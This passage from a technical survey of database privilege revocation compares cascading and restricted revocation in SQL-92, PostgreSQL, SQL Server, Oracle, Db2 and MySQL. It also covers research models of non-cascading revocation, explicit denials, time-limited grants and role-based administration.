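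The two tests differ more when a circle of grants gains a new source. In the earlier case with Z, A grants the right to X at time 5, X to Y at 10, Y back to X at 15, and X to Z at 20. This time, A also grants the right to C at time 7, and C grants it to Y at time 30. A then revokes its grant to X. Under the time-ordered test, Y keeps the right through C, while X and Z lose it. Under the path test, nobody loses the right, because the path from A through C to Y continues along Y's old grant to X and then to Z. Y made that old grant when its only authority came from X.

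The path test lets X keep the right because of a decision Y made before A had any objection, and Y may never learn that A has one. The time-ordered test removes the right, so Y has to make a new decision and might first ask why A revoked it. If A was only tidying up old grants or X has changed jobs, there is a good argument for the path test, because Y could grant the right again a moment later and removing it achieves little.

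With the path test, the system no longer has to store timestamps, but after a revocation it has to search the graph for paths from the owner. System R avoided this search by using timestamps.

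## CASCADE and RESTRICT in the SQL standard and in today's databases

The SQL standard uses the path test and offers a choice that System R did not. If a revocation would cut other grants off from the owner, the person revoking can use the keyword CASCADE to delete those grants as well, or RESTRICT to have the system reject the command. Both keywords are part of the REVOKE command in SQL-92, the 1992 edition of the standard. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (1992), a draft from July of that year, contains the detailed rules. Its grammar requires one of the two keywords, so B would have to type REVOKE SELECT ON T FROM D RESTRICT, or the same line ending in CASCADE.

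Vendors could claim conformance without implementing all of this. Entry SQL, the lowest level of SQL-92, has no REVOKE. Later editions of the standard put CASCADE and RESTRICT into separate features. The manual page *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE* for the database Mimer SQL lists the feature that includes CASCADE as outside the core of the 2016 standard. According to Microsoft, SQL without that feature also lets users revoke privileges only on objects in a schema (a named collection of tables and other objects) that they own. In a product with only the core, B could not take back the right it gave D, because T is in A's schema.

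### Abandoned privileges

The SQL standard defines each grant as a record of the grantee, the action, the object, the grantor and whether the grantee may pass the privilege on. The record has no timestamp, and if a grantor gives the same grantee the same privilege twice, the system removes the duplicate.

One grant directly depends on another if the second permits the first. D's grant to E directly depends on B's grant to D, because B's grant allowed D to pass the right on. It also directly depends on C's grant to D, even though C made that grant ten time units after D's grant to E. A grant to PUBLIC with the grant option can permit a grant by anyone.

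The standard represents these dependencies as a privilege dependency graph. Its nodes are grants, not parties, and an arrow runs from each grant to every grant that directly depends on it. A node without incoming arrows is independent. For an ordinary table, the independent node is the record that first gives the owner the privilege.

When a user issues a REVOKE, the system does the following:

1. It finds the grants that the command targets, which are the user's own grants of that privilege on that object to the named grantee.
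2. It looks for other grants that no path from an independent node reaches, except paths through a targeted grant. These grants are abandoned.
3. It looks for views and other objects whose owners would lose a privilege that the objects need. These are abandoned too.
4. Under RESTRICT, it rejects the command if step 2 or 3 found anything. Under CASCADE, it deletes the targeted grants together with everything abandoned.

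"Abandoned" therefore describes what would happen, and no abandoned privilege remains after the command finishes. For this reason, Fujitsu calls an abandoned privilege a "purely hypothetical situation" in its manual for the SESAM/SQL database.

If step 1 finds no grants, the draft calls for a warning, "privilege not revoked", rather than an error. For example, A never granted D anything, so if A tried to revoke D's right directly, A would get this warning and D could still read the table.

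### The eight grants by the path test

In the running example, B and C have both granted D the right to read T. D has granted it to E and F, and E has granted it to G. B now revokes D's right.

Only B's grant to D is a target. D's grants to E and F and E's grant to G still have a path from A through C to D. No grant is abandoned, so the command succeeds even with RESTRICT, and D, E, F and G can still read the table. Under System R's rule, E and G would have lost the right.

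Suppose C then revokes D's right too. This would leave no path to the grants that D and E made. RESTRICT rejects the command, so D and everyone else keep the right. CASCADE removes it from D, E, F and G.

The third row of this table starts again with all eight grants in place, and A revokes B's right.

| Command | Abandoned grants | With RESTRICT | Who loses the right with CASCADE | Who loses it in System R |
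| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B revokes D | none | succeeds | nobody | E and G |
| C then revokes D | D to E, D to F, E to G | fails | D, E, F and G | D and F, since E and G have already lost it |
| A revokes B instead | B to D | fails | B | B, E and G |

In the third case, A's command would abandon one grant, B's to D. D also has the right from C, so only B would lose access. RESTRICT still rejects the command, because it blocks any revocation that would abandon a grant, even if the recipient has the right from another source. A would learn that something depends on B's right, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that revoking it would cut off someone besides B.

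Under both the standard and System R, only A, B and C still hold the right once B and C have both revoked it from D. The two differ in when E and G lose access. System R removes their access as soon as B revokes D's right, while under the standard they keep it until D has no source left.

### Views and constraints

Under the standard, a cascade can also drop objects in other users' schemas. The standard considers a view abandoned if its owner would no longer be able to read one of the tables it uses. In the earlier example, H could read E's view of T. B's revocation does not affect this view because E still has the right to read T. If C then revokes with CASCADE, the system drops the view and H loses access too. With RESTRICT, a view that D had defined on T would block C's command, even if D had never granted anyone a right to T.

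Constraints can disappear in the same way. A constraint is a rule that the data must satisfy, for example that every department number in a table of employees must also occur in a table of departments. To write a constraint that refers to somebody else's table, a user needs the REFERENCES privilege on that table. If a cascade removes the privilege, the system deletes the constraint from the user's own table. Nobody loses access to anything, and programs that use the table keep running, but the table now accepts rows that the constraint would have blocked. Users would notice a missing view the next time they queried it, but they might not notice a missing constraint until somebody finds the bad data.

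### Taking back only the grant option

A user can also write REVOKE GRANT OPTION FOR, which lets the grantee keep the privilege but not pass it on. If the grantee owns a view of the table, they can still use the view but can no longer give others access to it.

The grantee may already have used the grant option, so the command still needs CASCADE or RESTRICT. The July 1992 draft has a different RESTRICT test for this case. The command fails with the error "dependent privilege descriptors still exist" if any grant directly depends on the one losing its option, even if the dependent grant has other support.

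In the running example, this has the odd result that the system accepts the stronger of two commands and rejects the milder one. With all eight grants in place, B can revoke D's right altogether with RESTRICT because of C's grant. If B tries to revoke only D's grant option, the command fails because D's grants to E and F directly depend on B's grant to D.

The draft's CASCADE wording for this case is no better. Its test for abandoned grants does not exclude paths through the grant that has just lost its grant option, so read literally, it would leave many of the grantee's own grants in place. The PostgreSQL 18.3 manual page *REVOKE* gives the rule that users would expect, which is that if the first user loses either the privilege or the grant option, CASCADE also revokes the privileges that depend on it.

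### PostgreSQL

O'Reilly's *REVOKE Statement* lists Db2, MySQL, Oracle, PostgreSQL and SQL Server as supporting the command "with variations". Of the five, PostgreSQL is the closest to the standard. It lets users omit the CASCADE or RESTRICT keyword and defaults to RESTRICT, so a plain REVOKE fails if other users' privileges depend on the one being revoked.

Users, including the owner, can revoke only the privileges they granted, so to stop D from reading T, A has to change the privileges of B and C. Following the approach in the manual, A would revoke the grant option from B and then from C, with CASCADE each time. B and C could still read the table, but D could not, and E, F and G would lose access too. A could then give B and C the grant option again, which makes four commands in all.

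PostgreSQL also prevents users from granting a privilege, with the grant option, back to anyone from whom they received it, directly or through others. In the circular case from System R, Y's grant back to X would fail. Without circles, it is safe to use the simple rule that Griffiths and Wade rejected, which stops a cascade whenever the grantee has another source. Any remaining source can be traced back through its grantors to the owner. Mimer's manual describes a rule of this kind, under which the system revokes a user's grants only when the user loses the last instance of the privilege with the grant option.

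Before version 16, PostgreSQL treated role membership differently from table privileges. A role can be a single user or a group whose members can use its privileges. The counterpart of the grant option is the ADMIN OPTION, which lets a member admit others. Older versions did not track which memberships depended on which, so CASCADE had no effect on them, and revoking a membership removed it even if other users had also granted it. Naylor (2020), in *document deviation from standard on REVOKE ROLE*, proposed a note in the manual to warn users that this differed from the standard. Since version 16, each membership has a recorded grantor, who must keep the ADMIN OPTION. A member with two grantors keeps the membership until both have revoked it, and CASCADE works as it does for tables.

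Recording the grantor also means that a revocation can fail to remove a privilege if the wrong role issues it. In *DROP ROLE as SUPERUSER*, a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, a database administrator describes running REVOKE ALL with CASCADE as a superuser, the most powerful kind of account, and the command silently did nothing. PostgreSQL carries out a superuser's command as if the object's owner had issued it, but somebody else had made these grants. The administrator had to switch to the grantor's role and repeat the command. CASCADE didn't help because it only extends a revocation to grants that depend on the one being revoked, and the original command matched no grants.

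In another thread, *Mystery with REVOKE PRIVILEGE*, Konstantin Knizhnik suggested as a remedy that a REVOKE with no named grantor could remove everybody's grants to that user, as most people would expect. Another developer replied that the standard clearly limits REVOKE to grants made by the user who issues it, or by the role named in the optional GRANTED BY clause.

That clause was of little use at the time. *Allow choosing specific grantors via GRANT/REVOKE ... GRANTED BY* (Bossart, 2026) explains that, for most kinds of privilege, PostgreSQL accepted only the current role in the clause, then ignored it and selected the best grantor by its own rules. Bossart's change of March 2026 lets users choose the grantor, but only from roles whose privileges they inherit, so an ordinary owner such as A gains no new power over grants by B or C. The change is in the release notes for version 19 (PostgreSQL,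 2026), but that version still had no release date in early October.

A user may still have access after a successful revocation. In PostgreSQL, a user's privileges are the sum of those granted directly, through roles and to PUBLIC. If PUBLIC can read T, D can still read T after D's own right is revoked.

### SQL Server

Microsoft's SQL Server has no RESTRICT keyword, which *2.1.1.25 F031-19, REVOKE statement* confirms for the 2008 R2 and 2012 versions. The current manual, *REVOKE (Transact-SQL)*, describes a stricter check, under which a REVOKE without CASCADE fails if the grantee received the permission with the grant option. The manual does not make this depend on whether the grantee has used the option. B's plain REVOKE against D would therefore fail even if D had never granted anything, whereas under the standard a REVOKE with RESTRICT would succeed.

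B learns from the error only that D could have passed the permission on. B must either look up whether D did or add CASCADE without knowing. People who see this error often will probably start adding CASCADE every time, and then the check no longer protects anyone.

According to the manual, CASCADE also revokes the permission from everyone to whom the grantee granted it, with no exception listed for a grantee who still has the permission from somebody else. Taken literally, B's revocation would remove the permission from E and F even though D still has it from C. Neither the standard nor System R would remove that much. The cascade also deletes any explicit denials of the same permission, so it can in principle give somebody more access.

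SQL Server lets more users revoke a permission. It records a grantor for each permission, but the owner of an object and anyone with the CONTROL permission on it can revoke permissions on that object, using an AS clause to name the grantor whose grant they are removing. In Microsoft's example, Mary and Raul have both granted Steven the same permission, and Mary removes Raul's grant by adding AS RAUL. With this clause, A could remove both of D's grants directly without changing B's or C's privileges, which is impossible in System R and possible only indirectly in PostgreSQL.

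### Oracle

Oracle distinguishes object privileges, such as reading one table, from system privileges, such as creating tables anywhere in the database. Revoking an object privilege cascades without any keyword. According to the manual for Oracle8i, an old version, if the user has granted the privilege to others, Oracle revokes it from them as well. The user loses the privilege immediately, unlike in System R, where a transaction that had already touched the table could keep using it. If several users granted the same privilege, the grantee keeps access until all of them revoke it.

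Oracle8i is less destructive to dependent objects than the standard. If a user loses a privilege that a view or stored procedure needs, the system marks the view as invalid and stops the procedure from running, but it keeps their definitions, so nobody has to rewrite them if the privilege is restored. Constraints, however, are dropped. To revoke a REFERENCES privilege that the user has already used to define a constraint, the revoker has to add CASCADE CONSTRAINTS. The revoker therefore has to confirm the loss of constraints, which would be harder to notice than the loss of a view or procedure.

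Oracle does not record who granted a system privilege, and revoking one does not cascade. If an administrator lets B create tables and grant that privilege to others, B grants it to C, and the administrator then revokes it from B, C can still create tables. Anyone who holds the privilege with the ADMIN OPTION can revoke it from C. For object privileges, only the user who made the grant or a user with the GRANT ANY OBJECT PRIVILEGE privilege can revoke it.

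### Db2 and MySQL

IBM, where System R originated, sells two versions of Db2 that handle revocation differently. In Db2 for z/OS, the mainframe version, revocation normally cascades, but the revoker can prevent this by adding NOT INCLUDING DEPENDENT PRIVILEGES. In Db2 for LUW, the version for Linux, UNIX and Windows, revocation does not cascade, and a user who can grant a privilege cannot necessarily revoke it. B and C can grant D the right to read T, but to revoke it they need the CONTROL privilege on T or an administrator's authority. A has CONTROL as the table's creator and can revoke D's right with one command, whoever granted it, while E, F and G keep theirs.

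MySQL does not cascade either. It keeps one entry for each user and table, so it does not record a second grant of the same privilege separately. Anyone who has the privilege and the grant option can revoke it from others. If B and C have both granted D the privilege and B revokes it, D loses it.

Db2 for LUW and MySQL thus allow grants that are no longer connected to the owner by a chain of grants, which the standard rules out. Bertino and colleagues required such a chain so that somebody could always revoke a grant. The chain isn't needed for that purpose if people other than the grantor can revoke, but they may forget to look for the grants that a departed user made.

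| System | REVOKE without a keyword | Does it cascade? | Is the grantor recorded? | Who may revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL-92 draft | not allowed | with CASCADE | yes | the grantor |
| PostgreSQL | acts as RESTRICT | with CASCADE | yes; tracked for role membership since version 16 | the grantor and members of the granting role; superusers act as the owner |
| SQL Server | fails if the grantee has the grant option | with CASCADE | yes | the owner and holders of CONTROL, including other people's grants |
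| Oracle, object privileges | cascades | yes | yes | the grantor and holders of GRANT ANY OBJECT PRIVILEGE |
| Oracle, system privileges | affects only the grantee | no | no | any holder with the ADMIN OPTION and holders of GRANT ANY PRIVILEGE |
| Db2 for z/OS | normally cascades | yes, unless the command excludes it | yes | the grantor and certain administrators |
| Db2 for LUW | affects only the grantee | no | yes | holders of CONTROL and certain administrators |
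| MySQL | affects only the grantee | no | for some privileges, but without effect | anyone with the privilege and the grant option |

Defaults vary even among products that have both keywords. *Restrict versus Cascade*, from Actian's manual for the Ingres database, describes the keywords much as the standard does. OpenSQL, a related Actian product, makes CASCADE the default. If D had the right only from C, and C ran REVOKE SELECT ON T FROM D, the command would fail in PostgreSQL, remove the right from four people in OpenSQL and remove it from one person in MySQL. An administrator who moves between these products, or runs a script written for one on another, can easily get the wrong result.

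### When to use which keyword

RESTRICT protects people whom the revoker may not know about. C can see its own grant to D but may not know that E, F and G rely on it, and a rejected command is at least a sign that somebody does. If the revocation is routine, for example because D has moved to another department, D can keep reading the table for another day with little harm while C finds out who else relies on the grant.

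Getting past the rejection with RESTRICT alone is harder. According to Fujitsu's manual, the user who granted a dependent privilege has to revoke it first. In the example, E would have to revoke G's right, and then D would have to revoke E's and F's, before C could revoke D's. So C needs the cooperation of D, who is about to lose access. If D has left the company, an administrator may have to act in D's name. If D is leaking data, D has a reason to refuse and can keep reading the table as long as C uses only RESTRICT.

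D could prepare for this by granting the privilege to a friend or creating a view that nobody uses, since either is enough to make RESTRICT fail. Neither can stop CASCADE, so the trick works only if the revoker hesitates to use CASCADE or the system does not support it. CASCADE is outside the core of the standard, so a product can conform without supporting it.

CASCADE takes effect immediately, without anyone else's help. It is the right choice when the revoker distrusts both the grantee and the grantee's decisions, because E, F and G are then under suspicion too. But it also harms people who had no part in the dispute. Their programs stop working, their views may be dropped, and the grants they made disappear along with those they received. Reissuing the first grant does not restore the rest, because D, E and everyone below them would have to repeat their own commands.

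For interactive use, PostgreSQL's default of RESTRICT seems better. A user who wanted CASCADE and got an error can repeat the command in a few seconds, whereas a user who cascaded by accident may need days to restore the revoked rights. But if a company uses a script to revoke departing employees' rights, and the script ignores errors, defaulting to RESTRICT means those employees will keep the rights they have passed on to others.

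Neither keyword fits an employee who has changed jobs, where D should lose the right and E, F and G should keep it. C can get this result with two steps, provided C knows about E and F. C first grants both of them the right directly, with the grant option, and then revokes D's right with CASCADE. The cascade deletes D's old grants to E and F, but both still have the right from C. G keeps it too, because E's grant to G now has a path through C's new grant. (Under System R's rule G would lose it, since E's grant to G is older than C's grant to E.)

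RESTRICT would not work for the second step because the revocation would still leave D's old grants to E and F abandoned, even though neither E nor F needs them any more. C also becomes the recorded grantor of rights that D decided to give, and has to repeat the procedure for every privilege and every person D gave access to.

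## Non-cascading revocation and explicit denials in the 1990s

Bertino and colleagues designed a single command that revokes a user's right but keeps the grants that user made, so an employee can be promoted without other people losing access. They presented a preliminary version in 1993 and the full model in 1997. A 1990 working draft of the SQL standard proposed a similar command, but they thought the draft did not address the problems of applying it.

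### Reissuing grants before the cascade

They call the new command a non-cascading revoke. It has two steps:

1. The system finds every grant that the revoked grant supports, and adds a copy with the revoker as the grantor. The copy keeps the original recipient, time and grant option.
2. The system then revokes the original grant with the ordinary cascade.

In the running example, B's grant to D at time 40 supports D's grants to E at time 50 and to F at time 70. If B revokes D's right without a cascade, the system first copies both of D's grants with B as the grantor. For example, it copies ⟨E, select, T, 50, D, yes⟩ as ⟨E, select, T, 50, B, yes⟩. It then deletes B's grant to D, and with it D's original grant to E, which has no other support. D's original grant to F survives because C's grant to D at time 60 supports it.

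This table lists each user's grantors, with the times of the grants. The last column starts again from the original eight grants.

| User | Before | After B revokes D | If C revokes D instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | B (40), C (60) | C (60) | B (40) |
| E | D (50) | B (50) | D (50) |
| F | D (70) | B (70), D (70) | C (70), D (70) |
| G | E (80) | E (80) | E (80) |

G keeps the right because the copies keep their original times. If B's new grant to E carried the time of the revocation, say 90, it could not support a grant that E made at time 80, and the cascade would delete G's right.

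When C revokes D's privilege, the system reissues D's grant to F but not D's grant to E. D gave E read access to the table at time 50, ten time units before C granted D anything, so E's access never depended on C's grant. D's grant to E also doesn't need a new grantor, because B's grant to D still supports it.

Griffiths and Wade defined revocation by what the records would contain if the revoker had never made the grant. Bertino and colleagues change the hypothetical: the records should be as if the revoker, instead of granting the privilege to D, had personally made all the grants that D made with it. (The system makes no copy of a grant back to the revoker, or of one that D made to D, since copying the latter would give D the right again.)

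If only B or only C revokes D's right, D can still read the table through the other's grant. If both revoke without a cascade, in either order, D loses the right. E then has it from B, F has it from both B and C, and G has it from E. An organization would want this result when D has changed jobs, and neither B nor C needs to know that E and F exist. A can also revoke B's right this way. A then becomes the recorded grantor of D's right and only B loses access, whereas System R would also cut off E and G.

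### Grants the revoker never made

After B's revocation, the records show that B gave E the right at time 50, although B did nothing then and may never have heard of E. If E later leaks data, an investigator who relies on the grant records will start with the wrong person.

Bertino and colleagues concede this and suggest that the system could either show the revoker which grants it is about to reissue in his name or keep a log of who originally entered each grant. They mention the log again under future work, because the non-cascading revoke otherwise removes the original grantor's name from the catalog.

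The notice seems more useful to B, who could read the list and decide to cut off E after all. But someone revoking a long-serving manager's rights might get a list of hundreds of names and approve it unread. An investigator could still learn from the log that D chose E, so a careful design would include both the notice and the log.

Reissuing also changes who can revoke. B can now take away E's right directly. F's right is harder to remove, because F now also has a grant from B. D could previously end F's right with one command, but that command would now leave B's grant in place.

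Views complicate the command further. Suppose D defined a view of T at time 55 and let another user, H, read it. If B now revokes D's right without a cascade, B has to become an owner of the view to appear as the grantor of H's right. The model therefore allows a view to have several owners, and the system drops the view only when the last owner asks it to. D can still read T but loses the right to read the view, because C's grant to D at time 60 came after the view was defined.

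B can take over a view only if B holds the privilege, with the grant option, on every table the view directly uses, and held it before D defined the view. If D's view combined T with a table that B cannot read, B could not become H's grantor, and H would lose access even though the revocation is non-cascading.

### Why D could get the right back

After a non-cascading revocation, everyone to whom D gave the grant option keeps it. Even when B and C have both revoked D's right, E, F or G can grant it back to D with a single command.

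The second extension in the 1997 model, the negative authorization, can prevent this. It adds a sign to the grant record, so ⟨D, select, −, T, 100, B, no⟩ means that at time 100, B denied D the right to read T. A denial overrides every grant of the same privilege to the same user, including later ones. Later work calls this lasting effect resilience. Cramer and colleagues point out that a denial has it only in systems where denials take precedence over grants.

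Other systems already had explicit denials. Bertino and colleagues describe the Andrew File System, where a denial overrode a grant but only a file's owner could issue either. SeaView, a database project at the research institute SRI, had a special "null" privilege that denied a user all access to an object, so an administrator could not forbid a user to insert rows while still letting the user read them. The 1997 model instead attaches each denial to one privilege.

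Denials also make exceptions easier to state. If 49 of the 50 members of a group should have access to a table, an administrator can grant access to the group and deny it to the remaining member, instead of making 49 separate grants.

### How a denial blocks a grant

If B denies D a right that D also holds from C, the records conflict. Bertino and colleagues keep both records and give the denial precedence, which they consider the safest way to resolve a conflict. They don't delete all the grants D has received, because B would then in effect be revoking C's grant, and users in their model can revoke only their own grants. They don't reject B's denial either, because B has the power to issue it.

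The denial blocks the grants to D without deleting them. The system marks each grant as unusable from its blocking time, which is either when the grantor made the grant or when D first received a denial that is still in force, whichever is later. If B denies D at time 100, the grants from B and C are blocked from time 100. If F then grants D the right at time 110, that grant is blocked immediately.

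If B withdraws the denial at time 120, D's grants become usable again without being reissued. Revoking a right and granting it again later, by contrast, does not restore the grants that the cascade deleted. A denial is therefore suitable for suspending someone during an investigation or recovering from a mistake. Bertino and colleagues knew of no existing mechanism that could suspend a privilege temporarily.

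While the denial stands, D can't read T, or grant or revoke the right to read it. The model has no way to deny only the grant option. It also doesn't allow denials on views, because two views of a table can contain some of the same rows. If D could read one view but not the other, the system would have to compare their definitions at every access and withhold the rows they share. A denial on the table itself applies to every view of it, so B's denial also stops D from reading T through a view.

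An implementation of the model on simulated catalogs of a commercial database needed only two more columns, one for the sign (positive or negative) and one to show whether a grant is blocked. The system updates the second column whenever somebody issues a denial, so an ordinary access check only has to look for a positive grant that is not blocked.

### Grants made before the denial

D granted the right to E and F before B's denial. The model keeps those grants, so E, F and G can still read T. D cannot revoke the grants while the denial stands, but others can. For example, B can revoke D's right with a cascade, which deletes the grants to E and G. B can instead deny E and F separately, if B knows about them.

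Bertino and colleagues say only that blocking the whole chain may not be desirable. That is reasonable if D is under suspicion but E and F are doing necessary work. But if D has been giving access to outsiders, B's denial stops D while the outsiders keep their access.

*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) makes the opposite choice. If A denies B a right in that model, B's earlier grant to C also becomes inactive, because an active grant needs an unbroken chain of active grants behind it. The system still deletes nothing, so lifting the denial restores the chain. Blocking the chain is therefore less drastic than a cascading revocation, though people further down lose access while the denial is in force.

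### Who may deny whom

In the 1997 model, anyone who holds a privilege with the grant option can deny it to anyone else except the table's owner. The system never blocks the grant it made to A when A created T.

Without this exception, B could deny A the right to read T. A could then no longer revoke B's right, since a denial also takes away the power to revoke, and B would effectively control A's table. Because the owner keeps that power and is at the start of every chain of grants, the owner can always remove a grant further down, even if everyone in between is blocked.

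In a footnote, Bertino and colleagues acknowledge that their rule might be too permissive, since any holder of the grant option can deny access to anyone except the table's creator. They say a system could control denials tightly by making the power to issue them a separate privilege from the power to grant, but they don't make that distinction in their own model.

The objection is more serious than the footnote suggests. If D expects B to revoke D's right, D can deny B first. This blocks B's own grant, so B can no longer revoke anything, including D's right. D can do the same to C. Whoever issues a denial first wins, because a blocked user cannot issue one in return. Only A can then resolve the dispute.

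Even A can revoke only records that A issued, so if B has denied C, A cannot withdraw the denial directly. A could revoke B's right with a cascade, but this would delete B's grant to D and the rights of E and G as well as the denial. A can instead revoke B's right without a cascade. The non-cascading revoke copies B's denials as well as B's grants and records A as their issuer, so A can then withdraw the denial against C. If A still trusts B, A has to grant B the right again.

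### DENY in SQL Server

SQL Server has a DENY command that resembles the 1997 model but limits who can use it. According to Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)*, a user needs the CONTROL permission on the object, or a higher permission that implies it, to issue a denial. The grant option is not enough, so B, C and D cannot deny each other access. CONTROL works much like the separate privilege that Bertino and colleagues suggested in their footnote.

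A denial in SQL Server overrides permissions that the user holds directly or through a group. As in the 1997 model, it does not affect the object's owner. It also does not affect members of sysadmin, the role for the server's most powerful administrators.

The two designs differ in how they treat grants made by the denied user. If A tries to deny D the right to read T, the DENY command fails because D has the grant option. A has to add CASCADE, which also denies the right to E and F, to whom D granted it. E and F then cannot read T even if someone else also granted them the right. A therefore cannot use DENY to suspend only D, which is the case Bertino and colleagues had in mind.

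In SQL Server, a later grant also removes a denial of the same permission on the same object, according to Microsoft's manual page for GRANT. A mistaken grant to D can therefore restore D's access, whereas in the 1997 model it would have no effect while the denial stood. A denial at a higher level does take precedence over the grant. An administrator could deny D read access to the whole schema that contains T, but D would then lose access to the schema's other tables as well.

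Another gap is that a denial on a whole table does not override a grant on one of its columns. If somebody has given D the right to read the salary column, D can still read it after A denies D access to the table. Microsoft calls this an inconsistency kept for backward compatibility and says it will remove it in a future release. Microsoft gave the same warning in an older edition of the page.

### Grants that expire

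A grantor often knows in advance when a right should end. *A Temporal Authorization Model* (Bertino, Bettini and Samarati, 1994) gives the example of a badge valid for one day. The model attaches a period of validity to each grant, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. In this early version, only a central administrator could make or withdraw grants.

The administrator can also make one user's right depend on another's. Suppose Alice can read a file from time 10 to 20 and again from 30 to 40. A rule with the operator WHENEVER lets Sam read the file during both periods. A rule with the operator ASLONGAS, entered at time 15, lets Matt read it only from 15 to 20, because his right ends the first time Alice's does and does not return when hers does.

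Such a rule works like a cascade that the administrator sets up beforehand, and it doesn't require Alice to have granted Matt anything. But the system has to keep some grants after they expire. Matt's access depends on whether Alice's right has been continuous since time 15, and one of the grants that covered that period may already have expired.

Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996), in *A Temporal Access Control Mechanism for Database Systems*, describe expiry as automatic revocation. They also add time-limited denials and let owners appoint administrators for their objects. If an owner removes an administrator, the system deletes every grant and rule that administrator specified for the object, which is the same kind of disruption criticized in the 1997 paper.

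In *A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model*, Bertino and colleagues combine periods of validity with the grant option. If B gives D the right until time 200, D can give it to E until time 200 at the latest, unless D has another source that lasts longer. When B's grant expires, the grants that depended on it have expired too, so the system does not have to search for them.

A time limit avoids the problem of the forgotten chain, but only if the grantor can predict when the right should end. B may know when D's contract ends but not when D will start leaking data. A short period limits the damage from a leak but requires frequent renewals. Renewing D's right also doesn't extend the right D gave to E. D has to grant E's right again, so E's work can be interrupted if D is absent.

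A grantor can also revoke a right for part of its period. Suppose all eight grants in the running example are open-ended, and B revokes D's right from time 100 to 120. E's right then splits into two parts, from 50 to 99 and from 121 onward, because B was D's only source of the right when D granted it to E. G's right splits the same way. F keeps the right throughout, since C's grant to D supports it. The table compares this with two other ways B could try to suspend D for the same period.

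| B's method | D from 100 to 120 | E and G | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascading revocation at 100, new grant at 121 | can read T through C's grant | lose the right until D and E grant it again | keeps the right |
| Denial at 100, withdrawn at 121 | cannot read T | keep the right | keeps the right |
| Revocation for 100 to 120 only | can read T through C's grant | lose the right for that period only | keeps the right |

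Only the denial stops D from reading the table. Revoking for a limited period saves D and E from having to grant the right again, but it has the same weakness as System R's revocation, because E and G lose access while D can still read the table.

Revocation can even give a user access, because a denial lasts only while its issuer holds the right. In the example with Ann, Bob, Ellen and Chris, Chris has also denied a user named David the right to read the object from time 60 to 70. When Ann revokes her grant to Bob from time 60 onward, Chris loses the right for that period, and the system deletes his denial. If David has the right from another source, he can now use it. The same can happen in the 1997 model. If A revokes B's right with a cascade, B's denial against D disappears, and D can read T again through C's grant.

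Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, in *An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning* (1998), extended the idea to rights that switch on and off repeatedly. For example, an administrator could give part-time staff access from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days between February and August 1997. The system would grant and revoke the right each working day without further commands. Ingres could already limit a grant to certain hours and days of the week, such as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. from Tuesday to Thursday, but it could not give a grant a start or expiry date, so an employee who left could keep the right during those hours until somebody revoked it.

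## Revocation in role-based delegation models, 1997 to 2003

Each grant in the running example covers one privilege on one table. In a role-based system, one command can take away all the privileges of a role when a user changes jobs. Between 1997 and 2003, researchers worked out who should be able to issue that command. Their models also let users delegate their roles to colleagues, which again raised the question of what happens to later delegations when an earlier one is revoked.

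Revoking a role is more complicated than revoking a single privilege because roles usually form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the privileges of the roles below it. For example, a project leader has all the privileges of a production engineer, who in turn has all those of an engineer. A user is an explicit member of a role if somebody assigned him to it, and an implicit member if he belongs to a more senior role. A project leader who is removed from the engineer role therefore keeps all his privileges, because he is still an implicit member of it.

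### Administrators who revoke what they never granted

A large organization can have thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, too many for a small central team. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, divide the work by creating administrative roles, each with power over some of the ordinary ones. Two relations define that power over users:

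- can_assign(x, c, Z) lets a member of administrative role x put a user into any role in the set Z, provided the user meets condition c. The condition lists roles that the user must or must not already have.
- can_revoke(x, Z) lets a member of x remove any user from any role in Z.

In both cases, members of administrative roles senior to x have the same power. In the paper's example, a project security officer can make any member of the engineering department an engineer or production engineer on the project, and can remove people from those roles. Only a department security officer or someone more senior can appoint or remove a project leader.

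Neither relation refers to who made an assignment. In System R, the grantor mattered because grants were personal decisions. Sandhu and colleagues argue that an administrator assigns a role because the organization needs somebody in it. If Alice makes Bob an engineer and later gives up her administrative post, that is no reason to remove Bob. If Alice and Charlie both assigned Bob to the role and he then moves to another project, a single removal by Alice, Charlie or Alice's successor Dorothy is enough. PostgreSQL treated role membership in much the same way before version 16.

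Under ARBAC97, the people Alice assigned to roles therefore stay in them after she loses her authority to assign. This suits an employee who has changed jobs, but is less suitable when an organization dismisses her for letting outsiders in. The model records an assignment only as a user and a role, not who made it, so somebody would have to find her assignments in a log.

The condition in can_assign is also checked only when a role is assigned. Suppose Alice makes Bob a production engineer, which requires him to be in the engineering department, and Charles then removes him from the department role. Bob remains a production engineer. Sandhu and colleagues think this can be useful, because Bob can leave gradually, one project at a time. To stop him from joining new projects in the meantime, administrators can put him in a role called "engineering frozen" and allow assignments only for users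 who are not in that role.

### Weak revocation and ARBAC97 strong revocation

Weak revocation removes only a user's explicit membership in one role. In ARBAC97, strong revocation also removes the user from every role senior to that one. Sandhu and colleagues define strong revocation as a series of weak revocations, each of which the administrator must be authorized to make. If any of them fails, the command has no effect.

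In this table, a project security officer tries to remove three users from the engineer role:

| User | Explicit roles | After weak revocation | After ARBAC97 strong revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob | engineer, production engineer | still has an engineer's privileges, as a production engineer | has neither role |
| Fay | production engineer | no change, since she was never an explicit engineer | has neither role |
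| Dave | engineer, production engineer, project leader | still has an engineer's privileges, as project leader | no change, since the officer cannot remove a project leader |

As an alternative to the all-or-nothing rule in cases like Dave's, the model lets the system carry out the revocations it can and ignore the rest. Dave would then lose two of his three explicit roles but keep every privilege he had, because his remaining role, project leader, inherits them all. If the department security officer later removed him as project leader, he would have no role left on the project, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule he would still be a production engineer.

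Removing a privilege from a role works in the opposite direction. A project leader inherits privileges from all the roles junior to it, so the strong form of this command removes the privilege from those roles as well. To be certain that project leaders can no longer do something, an administrator may therefore have to stop ordinary engineers from doing it too.

### Delegation by ordinary members

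Under ARBAC97, a professor who wants a teaching assistant to stand in for her has to ask an administrator to add him to the professor role, and ask again to remove him. In *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (2000), Barka and Sandhu proposed letting the professor do both herself.

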